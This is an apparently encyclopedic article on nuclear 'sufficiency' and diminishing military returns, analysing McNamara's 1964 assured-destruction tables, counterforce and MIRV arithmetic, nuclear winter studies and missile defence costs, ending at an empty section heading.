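# Diminishing military returns and "sufficiency" as a limit on peacetime arms buildups

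## The argument that enough weapons can be enough

In military planning, sufficiency is the policy of sizing a force to a stated task, regardless of the size of a rival's force. The idea has mattered most for nuclear weapons, a few of which can do damage that took whole air forces years in the Second World War. Strategists have argued since 1946 that a state with enough nuclear weapons gains little from having more. Some also argue that these diminishing returns can halt an arms buildup, a sustained peacetime increase in a state's weapons or military spending, even while the rivalry behind it continues.

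Some military tasks can be finished, and once a task is finished there is not much point in buying more weapons for it. This is surprising because arming against a rival seems to have no natural end, since each side has a reason to match whatever the other adds. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *Arms Races* (1958), counted thirteen such competitions since 1840, from the Anglo-French contest in warships to the American and Soviet contest in nuclear weapons. In his account, a race ends in war, in an agreement to stop, or in victory for one side when the other gives up. His list does not include a government stopping because it already has all the weapons it can use.

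### Marginal return and saturation

A general with ten targets to destroy and weapons that never fail needs one weapon for each target. The marginal return on a weapon is the extra military effect from adding it. In this example, it is one target destroyed for each of the first ten weapons and zero for any more, because no targets are left.

Real weapons sometimes fail, so the curve bends gradually. If each weapon has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, ten weapons fired at ten separate targets will destroy eight on average. Ten more, again one to each target, raise the average to 9.6, and a further ten raise it to 9.92. Each batch costs the same, but the second adds only 1.6 targets and the third about a third of one. Marginal returns never quite reach zero, and saturation is the range in which they are close to zero for a given task.

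The saturation point depends partly on how sure the buyer wants to be of destroying each target. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*, describes a review of American war plans under President Obama in which General Robert Kehler, who commanded the nuclear forces, told officials that one warhead gave a 75 percent chance of destroying a target and two gave a 90 percent chance. Saturation also depends on the task, so the same weapon can be useless for one purpose and valuable for another. If the enemy builds five new bases and military planners add them to the target list, weapons that were surplus become useful again.

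### Warheads, targets and retaliation

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or bomber that sends it toward its target. One missile can carry several warheads (the American Minuteman III carried three), so a limit on launchers does not by itself limit warheads. Planners call an attack on cities and industry countervalue, and an attack on the enemy's weapons, especially its nuclear forces, counterforce. A first strike is the nuclear attack that opens the war, and its most ambitious form is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim with nothing to fire back. A state has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive a first strike and retaliate.

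Strategists first argued that a limited number of weapons could be enough when the task was retaliation. The American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, reasoned that an aggressor who had to fear atomic retaliation would suffer more destruction in victory than any defeated nation ever had, so no victory would be worth it. A good chance of retaliation, or even a belief that there was a good chance, would be enough. Under those conditions, he thought, it would make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than the other.

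Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub took the same reasoning to its limit in *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (2010). Two of them taught at US Air Force colleges and the third was a serving colonel. In theory, they wrote, the smallest deterrent is two weapons, one that an adversary might destroy in a first strike and one that it knows it cannot. In practice they proposed 311 for the United States, with 100 land-based missiles, 192 submarine missiles and 19 bombers. A surprise attack that destroyed half would leave more than 150. They estimated that one 300-kiloton weapon detonated above central London on a workday would kill about 240,000 people instantly.

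Suppose a state needs *N* warheads to reach their targets after it has suffered a first strike. If a share *s* of its arsenal survives the strike, and a share *p* of the survivors gets through the enemy's defences, it needs an arsenal of *N* / (*s* × *p*) warheads. To land 100 when half survive and four in five get through, it needs 250. *N* depends on the rival's cities and industry, so new Soviet missiles would not have raised it. But a rival can try to lower both *s* and *p*, which would increase the number of warheads needed.

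Brodie made a similar allowance for waste. He calculated that if 500 bombs on target would practically eliminate a country's industry, an attacker with 5,000 could lose nine for every one that arrived and still achieve this. A large arsenal therefore does not prove that the task is large, because part of it may be a margin against losses.

### Finishing a task and beating a rival

A rival has only so many cities to destroy, and an attacker would hit the most important ones first. In *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), Brodie counted 92 American cities of 100,000 people or more, which together held about 29 percent of the population. He expected the return on further bombs to fall drastically once an attacker had destroyed those cities. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either side's economy, a lead of 6,000 to 2,000 would matter little. He contrasted this with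 armies, navies and air forces, where greater numbers had brought real security in the past.

A state can judge whether its army is the stronger one only by comparing it with its rival's. An army of 300,000 is strong beside one of 200,000 and weak beside one of 500,000. Two states can both be able to destroy each other's cities, but they cannot both have the stronger army, so if both insist on it, at least one always has a reason to keep building. Bad intelligence can give both of them a reason to build. In 1914, according to Huntington, the Germans thought the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

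The nature of the task does not determine what a government will aim for. Huntington distinguished absolute goals, where a state sets the level of arms it needs regardless of what others have, from relative goals, where it sets a ratio to others' arms. Britain used both at once, sizing its fleet of capital ships against other navies and its cruiser fleet by the needs of its empire. He argued that arms races would be impossible if every state had absolute goals, since each would arm without regard to the others. But he doubted that a state in an intense rivalry could keep to such a goal. He thought a government that announces one is more likely to be hiding a wish for superiority from its rivals, or hiding from itself the need to keep up with them. Among his examples was the American policy of "sufficiency of airpower" in 1956, which aimed at the ability to devastate the Soviet Union and not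 at a particular ratio to the Soviet air force.

The US Navy's proposal of the late 1950s is a clearer example of an absolute goal for a task that needs only a limited number of weapons. As Kaplan tells it, analysts at the Navy's think tank argued that the country needed only enough weapons to destroy the 100 largest Soviet cities, which 640 missiles on 40 submarines could do. The Soviets could not track the submarines, so building more weapons of their own would not matter. The Navy had its own interest in this argument, since the Air Force controlled the rest of the nuclear arsenal and most of the budget. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, declared a very similar requirement in 1964.

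### Sufficiency and its neighbours

Parity (matching a rival) and superiority (exceeding it) both tie the size of a state's arsenal to the rival's, whereas a sufficient force can be smaller or larger. Supporters of superiority usually want weapons for more than retaliation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Idea of Strategic Superiority*, a Cold War article, lists freedom of diplomatic action in peacetime, an expectation of acceptable outcomes in crises, and the ability to wage and survive war at any level. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) objects that such thinking turns weapons for preventing catastrophe into tools for extracting political concessions. Much of the disagreement over numbers is about which of these purposes nuclear weapons can serve.

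Sufficiency is not a form of disarmament. The 311-weapon proposal would have cut the American arsenal steeply, but Forsyth and colleagues allowed for designing, testing and deploying new weapons. A state whose forces could not survive a first strike would have to build up to reach sufficiency.

Saturation also differs from running out of money, because it stops a buildup when the next weapon is not worth buying even for a government that can easily pay for it. A state that cannot afford another division may stop while that division would still be very useful, and it will start again when its finances recover. Huntington noticed a similar resource limit in land armies, which could grow under universal military service until they were constrained by the number of civilians needed to support them.

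Governments and advocates use "sufficiency" to mean different policies. In his statement *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, President Nixon gave the word a military meaning and also a political one, which was having enough forces to keep the United States and its allies from being coerced. Global Security Review's *Strategic Sufficiency Is Not Enough* applies it to a counterforce task, with perhaps fifty American missiles holding 300 Chinese ones at risk. By that definition, the United States would need more missiles if China built more.

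### The four premises

The sufficiency argument is that saturation stops arms buildups. It depends on four premises, all of them necessary because each rules out a different way for a buildup to continue.

The argument for a ceiling assumes that once an arsenal reaches a certain size, more weapons help little with its task, as in Brodie's example of destroying cities. This assumption would be false if each new batch of weapons helped about as much as the one before.

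Independence is the premise that the number of weapons a state needs does not grow in step with its rival's forces. The state may still respond to its rival. It might, for instance, move its missiles to sea once, in response to a new threat, and then need no more of them however many the rival built. The premise would be false if the rival, by adding weapons or defences, could keep destroying or intercepting a larger share of the retaliatory force, so that the state had to keep adding warheads to land the same number. A Hoover Institution essay on *The Absolute Weapon* makes this objection to Brodie's comparison of 2,000 bombs with 6,000, arguing that the comparison holds only if neither side defends itself or reduces the other's arsenal.

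The sizing premise is that governments build only to that task. It would be false if they also bought weapons for other purposes, such as bargaining, prestige or insurance. Brodie himself did not expect states to stop at what he called the critical level. He wrote that nobody could know in advance exactly where it lay, and that nations would be eager to make political capital out of larger numbers. *A Primer on Analyzing Nuclear Competitions* (2019) adds that great powers have used nuclear forces to hedge against geopolitical and technological surprises and to make up for weaker conventional forces. Wohlstetter (1974) raised the more awkward possibility that one side's sufficiency could encourage the other to build more. A government that would like a favourable ratio, but not at any price, might build more precisely because it expects its rival to stand still, which would make superiority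 cheaper to achieve.

The last premise, no spillover, is that the resources a state frees by stopping one buildup do not feed another arms competition. It would be false if money, factories and engineers released from one saturated task went into a different race, so that total military effort stayed the same or rose. Huntington's account of Germany before the First World War illustrates this. After the Army Law of 1893, Germany's rulers believed that no other power could surpass their army, so they stopped expanding it and began building a navy, which set off a race with Britain. In 1911 they suddenly realised that they had fallen behind France and Russia on land. When the naval race slackened the following year, Germany returned to its race with France in military manpower.

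## McNamara's calculation and why the curve flattens

The best evidence for a ceiling is a table that Robert McNamara sent to President Johnson in December 1964. It was in a top-secret Department of Defense memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, in which he recommended what missiles, bombers and defences to buy over the next five years. He gave nuclear forces two jobs. Assured destruction was the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China "as viable societies" even after a surprise attack on American forces. Damage limitation was the ability to reduce the harm to the United States by destroying Soviet weapons before launch, shooting them down on the way, or sheltering people. Once the country had enough forces for assured destruction, he wrote, only damage limitation could justify more.

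The table below covers assured destruction. McNamara's analysts estimated how many Soviet citizens would die, and what share of Soviet industry would be destroyed, as more warheads reached Soviet cities. They assumed that each warhead had a yield of one megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT), about that of an American missile warhead at the time, and that the warheads were aimed to kill as many people as possible. They used a projected 1970 population of 240 million, of whom 140 million lived in towns, and assumed that people had little shelter from fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down after a nuclear explosion. McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001) reprinted the results in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The last two columns are calculated from the others by division.

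| Delivered one-megaton warheads | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of people killed | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead | Industry destroyed per 100 added warheads (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 | 50 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 | 15 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 | 0.5 |
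| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 | 0.25 |

Industrial targets run out quickly. The first 100 warheads destroy half of Soviet industry, but going from 400 to 1,600 raises the share destroyed by only six percentage points. A planner who wanted to wreck the Soviet economy would have had almost no reason to deliver more than 400.

Deaths do not level off in the same way. Going from 400 to 800 warheads kills another 26 million people, slightly more than the first 100 warheads kill. Each doubling from 100 up to 1,600 adds between 8 and 11 percentage points to the share of the population killed. The deaths caused by one more warhead fall by roughly half with each doubling, with no sudden drop at any point.

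McNamara told Johnson that returns began to diminish rapidly beyond about 400 warheads, a point strategists came to call the "knee" of the curve. The industry figures have a knee between 200 and 400 warheads. The population figures flatten more gradually, so they make 400 a natural stopping place only if killing 28 percent of the population is enough for deterrence, a judgment that can't be made from the table.

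McNamara gave Johnson another estimate that agrees with the far end of the curve. If the missiles the government had already authorised were all aimed at cities, those that survived a Soviet first strike would kill 105 million people and destroy about 78 percent of industry. In the table, that damage corresponds to roughly 1,100 delivered warheads. About 600 more weapons from bombers would add 10 to 15 million deaths, or 17,000 to 25,000 per weapon, and raise the share of industry destroyed by one or two percentage points.

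The shape of the curve also depends on the target country. McNamara included a matching table for a Soviet attack on the United States with ten-megaton warheads. A hundred warheads would kill 42 percent of Americans, and 800 would kill 78 percent. The share of American industry destroyed would rise from 39 percent at 100 warheads to 50 at 200, 61 at 400 and 71 at 800, or about ten points with each doubling. A Soviet planner using these figures would have found no knee in the curve for American industry up to 800 warheads.

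### The later version of the table

The most commonly quoted figures are slightly different. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the strategy of these years summarises *How Much Is Enough?*, a 1971 book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had both worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. In that summary, 100 delivered one-megaton warheads kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred warheads kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. McNamara used the same figures in his public statements to Congress.

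So the first 100 warheads kill 12 million more people in the later version than in the one Johnson saw. The historians don't explain the difference. Population growth can explain very little of it, since the later version's 37 million deaths are 15 percent of a population of about 247 million, compared with 240 million in the 1964 table. The later analysts may have matched the first warheads more closely to the most crowded districts. This is a guess, but it would fit the gap in the share killed, which shrinks from four percentage points at 100 warheads to two at 200.

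The choice of version affects the shape of the curve less than it affects how many warheads are needed to reach a given threshold. If deaths rise in a straight line between the published points, killing 20 percent of the population takes about 220 warheads on the 1964 figures and about 180 on the later ones.

### Why each warhead adds less

The distribution of Soviet population and industry supports Brodie's expectation that returns would fall once an attacker had destroyed the largest cities. The ten largest Soviet cities held 20 million people and a quarter of the country's industry. The cities ranked 101st to 200th together held fewer than 15 million people and 9 percent of industry. McNamara calculated that beyond about 850 warheads, the United States would be using megaton weapons on towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

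The list of towns also leaves out about 100 million of the 240 million Soviet citizens in the calculation, and only fallout or a stray warhead would kill them. At 1,600 warheads, the table shows 97 million dead in the towns and 21 million outside them. Some 43 million townspeople would still be alive, which is one reason the death toll was still rising at the end of the table.

The Soviet government could have moved the curve with fallout shelters alone. When McNamara's analysts modeled the same attacks against a country with shelters for its whole population, the share of people killed by 400 warheads fell from 28 percent to 21 percent. Killing a quarter of the population took about 560 warheads instead of about 330. The figures for industrial damage did not change.

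Making the bombs bigger does not get round the problem, because yield has diminishing returns of its own. Blast spreads out through a volume of air, so the distance at which it still has a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield. The area on the ground grows with the square of that distance. Putting the two together:

area destroyed by blast ∝ *Y*^(2/3)

where *Y* is the yield. Planners call *Y*^(2/3), with the yield in megatons, the weapon's equivalent megatonnage. A one-megaton warhead has ten times the yield of a 100-kiloton warhead, but its blast covers only about 4.6 times the area. Ten separate 100-kiloton warheads have the same total yield as the single megaton and cover more than twice as much ground. This is one attraction of putting several small warheads on a missile.

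The two-thirds rule does not explain why McNamara's curve flattens, because all the warheads in his calculation had the same yield. It matters when comparing arsenals. A modern 475-kiloton warhead counts for about 0.61 equivalent megatons, and one of the ten-megaton Soviet weapons in his other table counts for about 4.6. It also means that a government that has run out of large cities to target gains little from larger bombs, since the blast of a ten-megaton bomb on a town of 20,000 can kill at most 20,000 people.

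### How much destruction was enough

To derive a number of weapons from the curve, McNamara had to decide how much destruction would deter. He did not begin with that figure. According to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor*, a summary for the president's military adviser, McNamara wanted in 1961 to avoid both a "minimum deterrence" posture and a full first-strike capability. He rejected minimum deterrence because deterrence might fail, and the United States would then need to be able to hit military targets.

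McKinzie and colleagues date the first numerical threshold to a memorandum that McNamara sent President Kennedy in November 1962. The threshold was 25 percent of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of industrial capacity. The same passage appears word for word in the memorandum of December 1964. The 55 million figure suggests that he carried the passage over from an earlier paper, since it is a quarter of 220 million and the 1964 table uses a population of 240 million.

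*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, written by budget director Kermit Gordon in December 1963, quoted that year's objective as the destruction of 150 Soviet cities, 30 percent of the population (68 million people), half of industry, and the government and military controls. A year later, the threshold was a smaller share of the population and a larger share of industry.

In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara told Johnson in November 1965 that the United States "cannot and need not state with precision" what destruction would deter, but had to provide whatever level was needed regardless of cost. In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), a speech in San Francisco, he told the public that 400 delivered weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. His own 1964 table had put the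 figures at 28 percent and 74 percent. By the end of the decade the official requirement, as Enthoven and Smith reported it, was 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. They described it as a judgment reached by the defence secretary and accepted by the president, Congress and apparently the public. The Pentagon's annual report for fiscal year 1979 instead expressed the task as destroying at least 200 major Soviet cities.

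None of these documents bases the threshold on evidence about Soviet leaders, such as the losses they had accepted in the past or what they valued most. McNamara wrote only that it "seems reasonable to assume" that such losses would destroy the Soviet Union as a society, and that this would be intolerable to any industrial nation.

There are signs that McNamara took the numbers from the calculations instead. The 150 largest Soviet cities held 27 percent of the population and 69 percent of industry. When he compared different weapons for assured destruction in 1964, he aimed each of them at "about 150 cities", which he described as holding a quarter of the people and two-thirds of the industry. The threshold in that memorandum therefore nearly matches the share of people and industry in the targeted cities. It does not come from the knee of the curve, which is at 400 warheads. On the 1964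 table, destroying two-thirds of industry takes about 240 warheads, and killing a quarter of the population takes about 330.

The 1963 threshold seems to have come from the forces McNamara was proposing. That August, the Pentagon estimated that a force including 1,200 Minuteman missiles would, on pessimistic assumptions, kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 51 percent of industry. By November, the objective was to kill 30 percent of the population and destroy 50 percent of industry. The match could be a coincidence, and it proves nothing about McNamara's motives. But if the threshold was taken from the force's expected performance, it cannot show that the force was the right size.

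A critique circulated in the White House that autumn, and the State Department later printed it. Its author pointed out that the Pentagon had justified its missile forces in 1961 by the need to attack Soviet weapons, in 1962 by the need to limit damage, and in 1963 by assured destruction, while the proposed number of long-range missiles had hardly changed, from 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972. The author also asked, "How much 'assurance' of how much destruction is enough?" Adding 250 Minuteman missiles to a force of 950 raised expected Soviet deaths from 68 percent of the population to 71 percent, which was clearly not worth the money. The addition seemed to matter only on pessimistic assumptions, under which it raised deaths from 25 percent to 30 percent.

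Those pessimistic assumptions combined six separate unfavourable outcomes, including better Soviet missiles, less reliable American ones, and Soviet shelters and missile defences. The critic calculated that if each were as likely as the expected outcome, and all were independent, the chance of all six occurring together would be one in 64. Some might well occur together, since a Soviet government spending heavily on missiles might also spend heavily on defences, and the true chance would then be higher. Even so, much of the case for the larger force rested on insurance against an unlikely combination.

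The threshold's imprecision may not matter much for deterrence. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the Second World War, and every version of the threshold implies far more deaths than that, in a few hours instead of four years. It is hard to imagine a government that would accept the deaths of 20 percent of its people but not 25 percent. The imprecision matters more for procurement, because each step along the flat part of the curve requires hundreds of warheads.

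### From delivered warheads to an arsenal

Every number so far counts warheads that arrive and explode. As before, the arsenal behind them has to allow for the share that survives a first strike (*s*) and the share that gets through the enemy's defences (*p*). McNamara's 1964 memorandum counts two more losses, since only a share of the force is on alert (*a*) and only a share of the surviving weapons work (*r*). The arsenal needed to deliver *N* warheads is then

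*N* / (*a* × *s* × *r* × *p*)

The rates are hard to know, but McNamara's cost figures give some idea of them. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, a paper for the fiscal 1968 budget, compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of missile payload. For the Minuteman II, a missile in an underground silo, the cost was $4.5 million for payload in the inventory and $6.2 million for payload that was on alert and reliable. It rose to $6.9 million if the payload also had to survive a light Soviet attack, and to $62 million if it had to survive a heavy one. Dividing the first figure by each of the others gives a usable share of about 73 percent before any attack, 65 percent after a light attack and 7 percent after a heavy one. For the Polaris A-3, a missile carried by submarines, the usable share was 45 percent in every case, because the Soviets could not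 find the submarines.

Suppose the United States wants to deliver 400 warheads, each missile carries one, and 80 percent of working missiles get through. The 80 percent is an illustrative assumption, and the other rates come from McNamara's costs.

- Minuteman, light attack: 400 / (0.73 × 0.9 × 0.8), or about 760 missiles.
- Minuteman, heavy attack: 400 / (0.73 × 0.1 × 0.8), or about 6,850 missiles.
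- Polaris, either attack: 400 / (0.45 × 0.8), or about 1,110 missiles.

The task and the list of cities are the same in all three cases. A Soviet buildup could multiply the number of silo missiles needed by nine without changing the number of warheads that had to land, but it would not raise the number of Polaris missiles needed.

McNamara's own examples were less extreme. He calculated that attacking the 150 largest cities would take 540 Minuteman missiles alone, 640 Polaris missiles alone, or 160 B-52 bombers alone, if the bombers carried a new short-range missile. If the Soviets put missile defences around 15 cities and aimed 300 missiles at the Minuteman silos, the Minuteman requirement rose to 950.

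Military planners working on the war plan wanted more certainty than this. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes a June 1964 Joint Staff review that set a 95 percent damage requirement for the highest-priority nuclear targets. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, meeting that requirement takes two warheads per target instead of one.

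### Fire, and the count of 2001

McNamara's analysts allowed for fallout, but nothing in their published assumptions suggests that they counted deaths from fire. Later planners certainly left fire out. In the 1970s the Pentagon used a shorthand formula for attacks on cities that counted only blast and the first burst of radiation. It also assumed that everyone was indoors at night in multistorey concrete buildings, where people are least vulnerable to blast.

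A large nuclear explosion over a city also starts fires across a wide area, and these can merge and kill people well beyond the range of the lethal blast. McKinzie and colleagues compared several ways of estimating deaths from the same attack on Russia, in which 150 Minuteman III missiles each carried one 300-kiloton warhead. They estimated 9.4 million deaths if everyone was in reinforced-concrete buildings, 31.5 million using a general blast model, and 56.2 million using physicist Theodore Postol's model of mass fires. The sixfold range comes entirely from assumptions about how people die.

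They also modelled an attack on Russia with the 192 warheads of a single Trident submarine, each of 475 kilotons. The mass-fire model gave 54.3 million deaths, fewer than for the 150 smaller warheads, because the submarine's warheads could not all be aimed at the most populous targets. The eight warheads on each missile had to land within 200 kilometres of each other, so some large but isolated cities, such as Murmansk, were left out and the extra warheads went to smaller places. The submarine's targets were also all in European Russia.

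The group then recalculated how many warheads it would take to kill 25 percent of a target's population, McNamara's threshold. They assumed that a 475-kiloton warhead would kill everyone within nine kilometres, the distance to which Postol's model predicts mass fires, and placed non-overlapping circles of that size over the most densely populated areas. The totals were 51 warheads to attack Russia, 124 for the United States, 300 for all of NATO, 368 for China, 19 for Britain and four for North Korea.

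The 2001 figure of 51 warheads for Russia is far below the 330 or so in McNamara's table, even though each new warhead has only about 60 percent of the blast area of the old ones. Fire accounts for part of the difference. There were also fewer people to kill, since Russia had 152 million people in 1999, against the 240 million projected for the whole Soviet Union in 1970. The 2001 method also counts everybody in the circle as dead and nobody outside it, and it leaves out industry. The figure includes only warheads that reach their targets. If 80 percent of missiles work, as the group assumed for its own scenarios, delivering 51 warheads takes 64 launches, not counting missiles lost to an enemy attack.

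A threshold set as a percentage of population gives an odd result for China. A quarter of its population was 320 million people, and threatening that many would take 368 warheads. Each warhead would threaten about 870,000 people, more than the average in Russia or the United States, yet China comes out as the hardest country to deter. China's government would presumably also find the loss of 80 million people intolerable, and on these assumptions fewer than 100 warheads could cause it. If the threshold were a fixed number of deaths, deterring China would take no more warheads than deterring Russia, and probably fewer.

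McKinzie and colleagues used their results to argue for cutting the American force to a few hundred warheads that could survive an attack. Other strategists object that the ability to destroy cities is a poor measure of deterrence and that larger forces deter better. The recount shows that returns probably drop off at a smaller force than McNamara thought, but it does not settle that dispute.

### Soot, harvests and a limit of 100

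The calculations above cover only damage inside the country attacked. Burning cities also give off black soot. If enough of it rises into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, it can stay for years, block sunlight and shorten growing seasons around the world, including in the country that attacked. Scientists call the severe form of this effect nuclear winter. If it is real, one more warhead on a city can have a negative marginal return for the attacker, even if nobody fires back.

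Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger put a number on this idea in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (2018). They assumed, in the attacker's favour, that nobody retaliates, that the attacker suffers only from the damage to the climate and to trade, and that it is a rich country with plenty of farmland. They considered attacks with 7,000, 1,000 and 100 weapons, and for the smallest they assumed a milder "nuclear autumn" that cuts world food production by about 10 percent. They concluded that using more than 100 weapons would do unacceptable damage to the attacker's own society. They also argued that 100 would be enough to deter any adversary, even China, the most populous country at the time, so they saw no rational case for paying to maintain more.

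Pearce and Denkenberger's limit is based on the number of weapons that explode, but they apply it to the number a state owns. At the rates used earlier for Minuteman after a light attack, an arsenal of 100 would land about 53. That is just enough for a quarter of Russia's population on the 2001 count, and less than half the number needed for a quarter of the US population. A state could accept their whole climate argument and still want several hundred weapons, while planning to use no more than 100. Their threshold for "unacceptable" damage is also a judgment, as McNamara's was. Their argument also applies more to a state considering a first strike than to one that has already lost its cities and is deciding whether to retaliate.

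Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put into the stratosphere. In 2007 Alan Robock, Owen Brian Toon and colleagues simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons. They assumed the war would put five million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found that the planet would cool by more than one degree Celsius for several years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled the fires from the same war in more detail. It found that most of the soot would stay low enough for the weather to remove it, and that lasting global cooling was very unlikely. Robock and Toon replied that the Los Alamos team had based its fire on an American suburb with too little in it to burn.

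Scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, reported in 2020 that the result depended heavily on the amount of fuel. Sparse fuel kept the smoke low, while dense fuel sent it high enough to cool the climate for years. A US National Academies committee reviewed the question in 2025 and found large uncertainties at several steps, from what would burn to how high the smoke would rise.

If the amount of fuel matters this much, no single number of warheads marks the point where returns turn negative, because 100 explosions over dense city centres would produce far more soot than 100 over missile silos. If the Los Alamos result also holds for larger wars, the climate argument for a limit of 100 becomes much weaker. McNamara's ceiling would still hold, because it is based on the small number of large cities.

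## Tasks whose requirements grow with the rival's forces

A country can double its missile silos in a few years, while its number of large cities hardly changes from one decade to the next, whatever its government spends on weapons. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, called the set of city targets "more or less a constant". He wrote that the ability to destroy weapons depends on how many the enemy has, how strong its silos are, and which side fires first.

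Counterforce requirements depend on the rival's forces almost by definition, since those forces are the targets. It is harder to judge whether retaliation requirements are independent of the rival's forces, because a rival can use its own counterforce weapons and defences to wear down the retaliatory force.

### The counterforce sum

An attacker who wants to destroy silos needs

warheads launched = targets × warheads per target / reliability

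where reliability is the share of missiles that work. Planners usually allow two warheads for a silo, because only a very close hit will destroy one. If 80 percent of missiles work, attacking 300 silos takes 300 × 2 / 0.8 = 750 warheads, and attacking 600 takes 1,500. Each silo the enemy adds costs the attacker another 2.5 warheads.

Some silos would still survive. If each warhead that arrives has an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, two arriving at each silo would leave 4 percent of them intact, or 12 out of 300. That assumes the attacker can see which missiles failed and replace them in time. If it has to fire all 750 warheads at once, two at half the silos and three at the other half, the failures are spread unevenly across the silos and about 26 survive.

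Doubling the number of silos more than doubles the warheads an attacker needs to hold constant the number of missiles that survive to be fired back. The plan that left 12 of 300 silos intact would leave 24 of 600. To get back down to 12, the attacker has to land a third warhead on 375 of the 600 silos, which raises the total it needs from 1,500 warheads to about 1,970. The 300 added silos therefore require about 1,200 more warheads.

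The enemy can also respond by strengthening its existing silos instead of building new ones. In Leitenberg's example, a missile of moderate accuracy and yield could destroy a silo built to withstand a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not one strengthened to withstand 2,000.

*Sizing Post-Cold War Nuclear Forces* (Oelrich 2001), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon, calculated how many warheads an attack on Russia's nuclear forces would need. On an ordinary day those forces presented just over 400 targets, of which 380 were missile silos. The rest were ten unprotected garrisons holding 360 truck-mounted missiles, two bomber bases, and fewer than a dozen targets for the submarines in port. An attack that used two warheads on each silo and more on the best targets would need fewer than 1,000 warheads. Oelrich estimated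 that even if the attack destroyed every bomber, mobile missile and submarine, about 19 silo missiles carrying around 150 warheads would survive.

Once the trucks leave their garrisons, an attacker who does not know where they are has to blanket the whole area they could have reached. Oelrich assumed a speed of 30 kilometres an hour, so after one hour a truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 3,000 square kilometres. A one-megaton explosion would wreck trucks over about 60 square kilometres, so covering the circle takes 50 equivalent megatons. After a day the circle has a radius of perhaps 500 kilometres, and covering it takes about 13,000 equivalent megatons. He thought the real figure would be lower, since trucks need roads and bridges, but still prohibitive.

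Barraging an area takes the same number of warheads whether it holds ten missile trucks or a hundred, so a state with mobile missiles gains more from an extra hour of warning, which lets the trucks spread farther, than from extra missiles. The same applies at sea. Oelrich estimates that attacking submarine patrol areas would take dozens of warheads if the attacker struck only the surface ships protecting them, and tens of thousands for a barrage. Even the smaller attack would be too slow to stop the submarines from launching.

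Oelrich's calculation for retaliation is much simpler. Fewer than 500 power stations generated most of Russia's electricity. Aiming one warhead at each would destroy about 80 percent of them if four in five warheads worked, and it would not matter much which ones survived. Russia would not increase the number of targets by building more missiles.

### Several warheads on one missile

In the late 1960s American engineers were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that a single missile could send to different targets. MIRVs matter for the counterforce calculation because it counts warheads, and the missile in one silo can carry several.

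If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that needs 2.5 warheads to destroy a silo uses 2.5 missiles to destroy one, so it loses missiles faster than the enemy does. With three warheads on each missile, it uses 0.83 of a missile per silo, and with ten it uses a quarter. If the enemy's missiles also carry ten warheads, the attacker uses 2.5 warheads to destroy ten. Multiple warheads therefore make a silo missile both a more effective weapon and a more valuable target, which gives each side a reason to fire first. A submarine at sea gains the firepower without becoming easier to hit, as long as the enemy can't find it.

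In 1966 McNamara had his analysts estimate what would happen if the Soviets put six warheads on each of their heaviest missiles, the SS-9. This went beyond what American intelligence expected. In this case, the Soviets had 450 missile warheads in fiscal year 1970 and 2,225 in 1974, with 200 of the SS-9s carrying six each. The number of Minuteman missiles surviving an attack fell from 710 to 90, while the American submarines survived as before.

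By the time Leitenberg wrote, the Soviets had enough accurate warheads on land-based missiles to aim two at every American silo, while the United States had too few to do the same to the larger Soviet force.

### Missile defence and the price of beating it

A defence that stopped a fixed share of warheads would lower *p*, the share that gets through, in the earlier formula, but real defences run out of interceptors. If the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead, 1,000 interceptors can engage 500 warheads, and any further warheads get through. The attacker can add 500 warheads, or a few hundred cheap decoys that the radar can't tell from warheads, and get roughly as many warheads through as before the defence was built.

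Which side gives up depends on relative costs. A cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on a measure with what the other must spend to cancel it. If a government can cancel its rival's $4 billion defence with $1 billion of extra missiles, the ratio is four to one against the defender, which loses the competition unless it is much richer or much more determined.

Deaths rise more and more slowly as warheads are added, which makes extra warheads nearly useless to an attacker but also makes defence expensive. In McNamara's 1964 table, a defence that stopped half of a 1,600-warhead attack would have cut Soviet deaths only from 118 million to 94 million. It would have had to stop nearly every warhead to save most of the population.

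### What Nike-X would have bought

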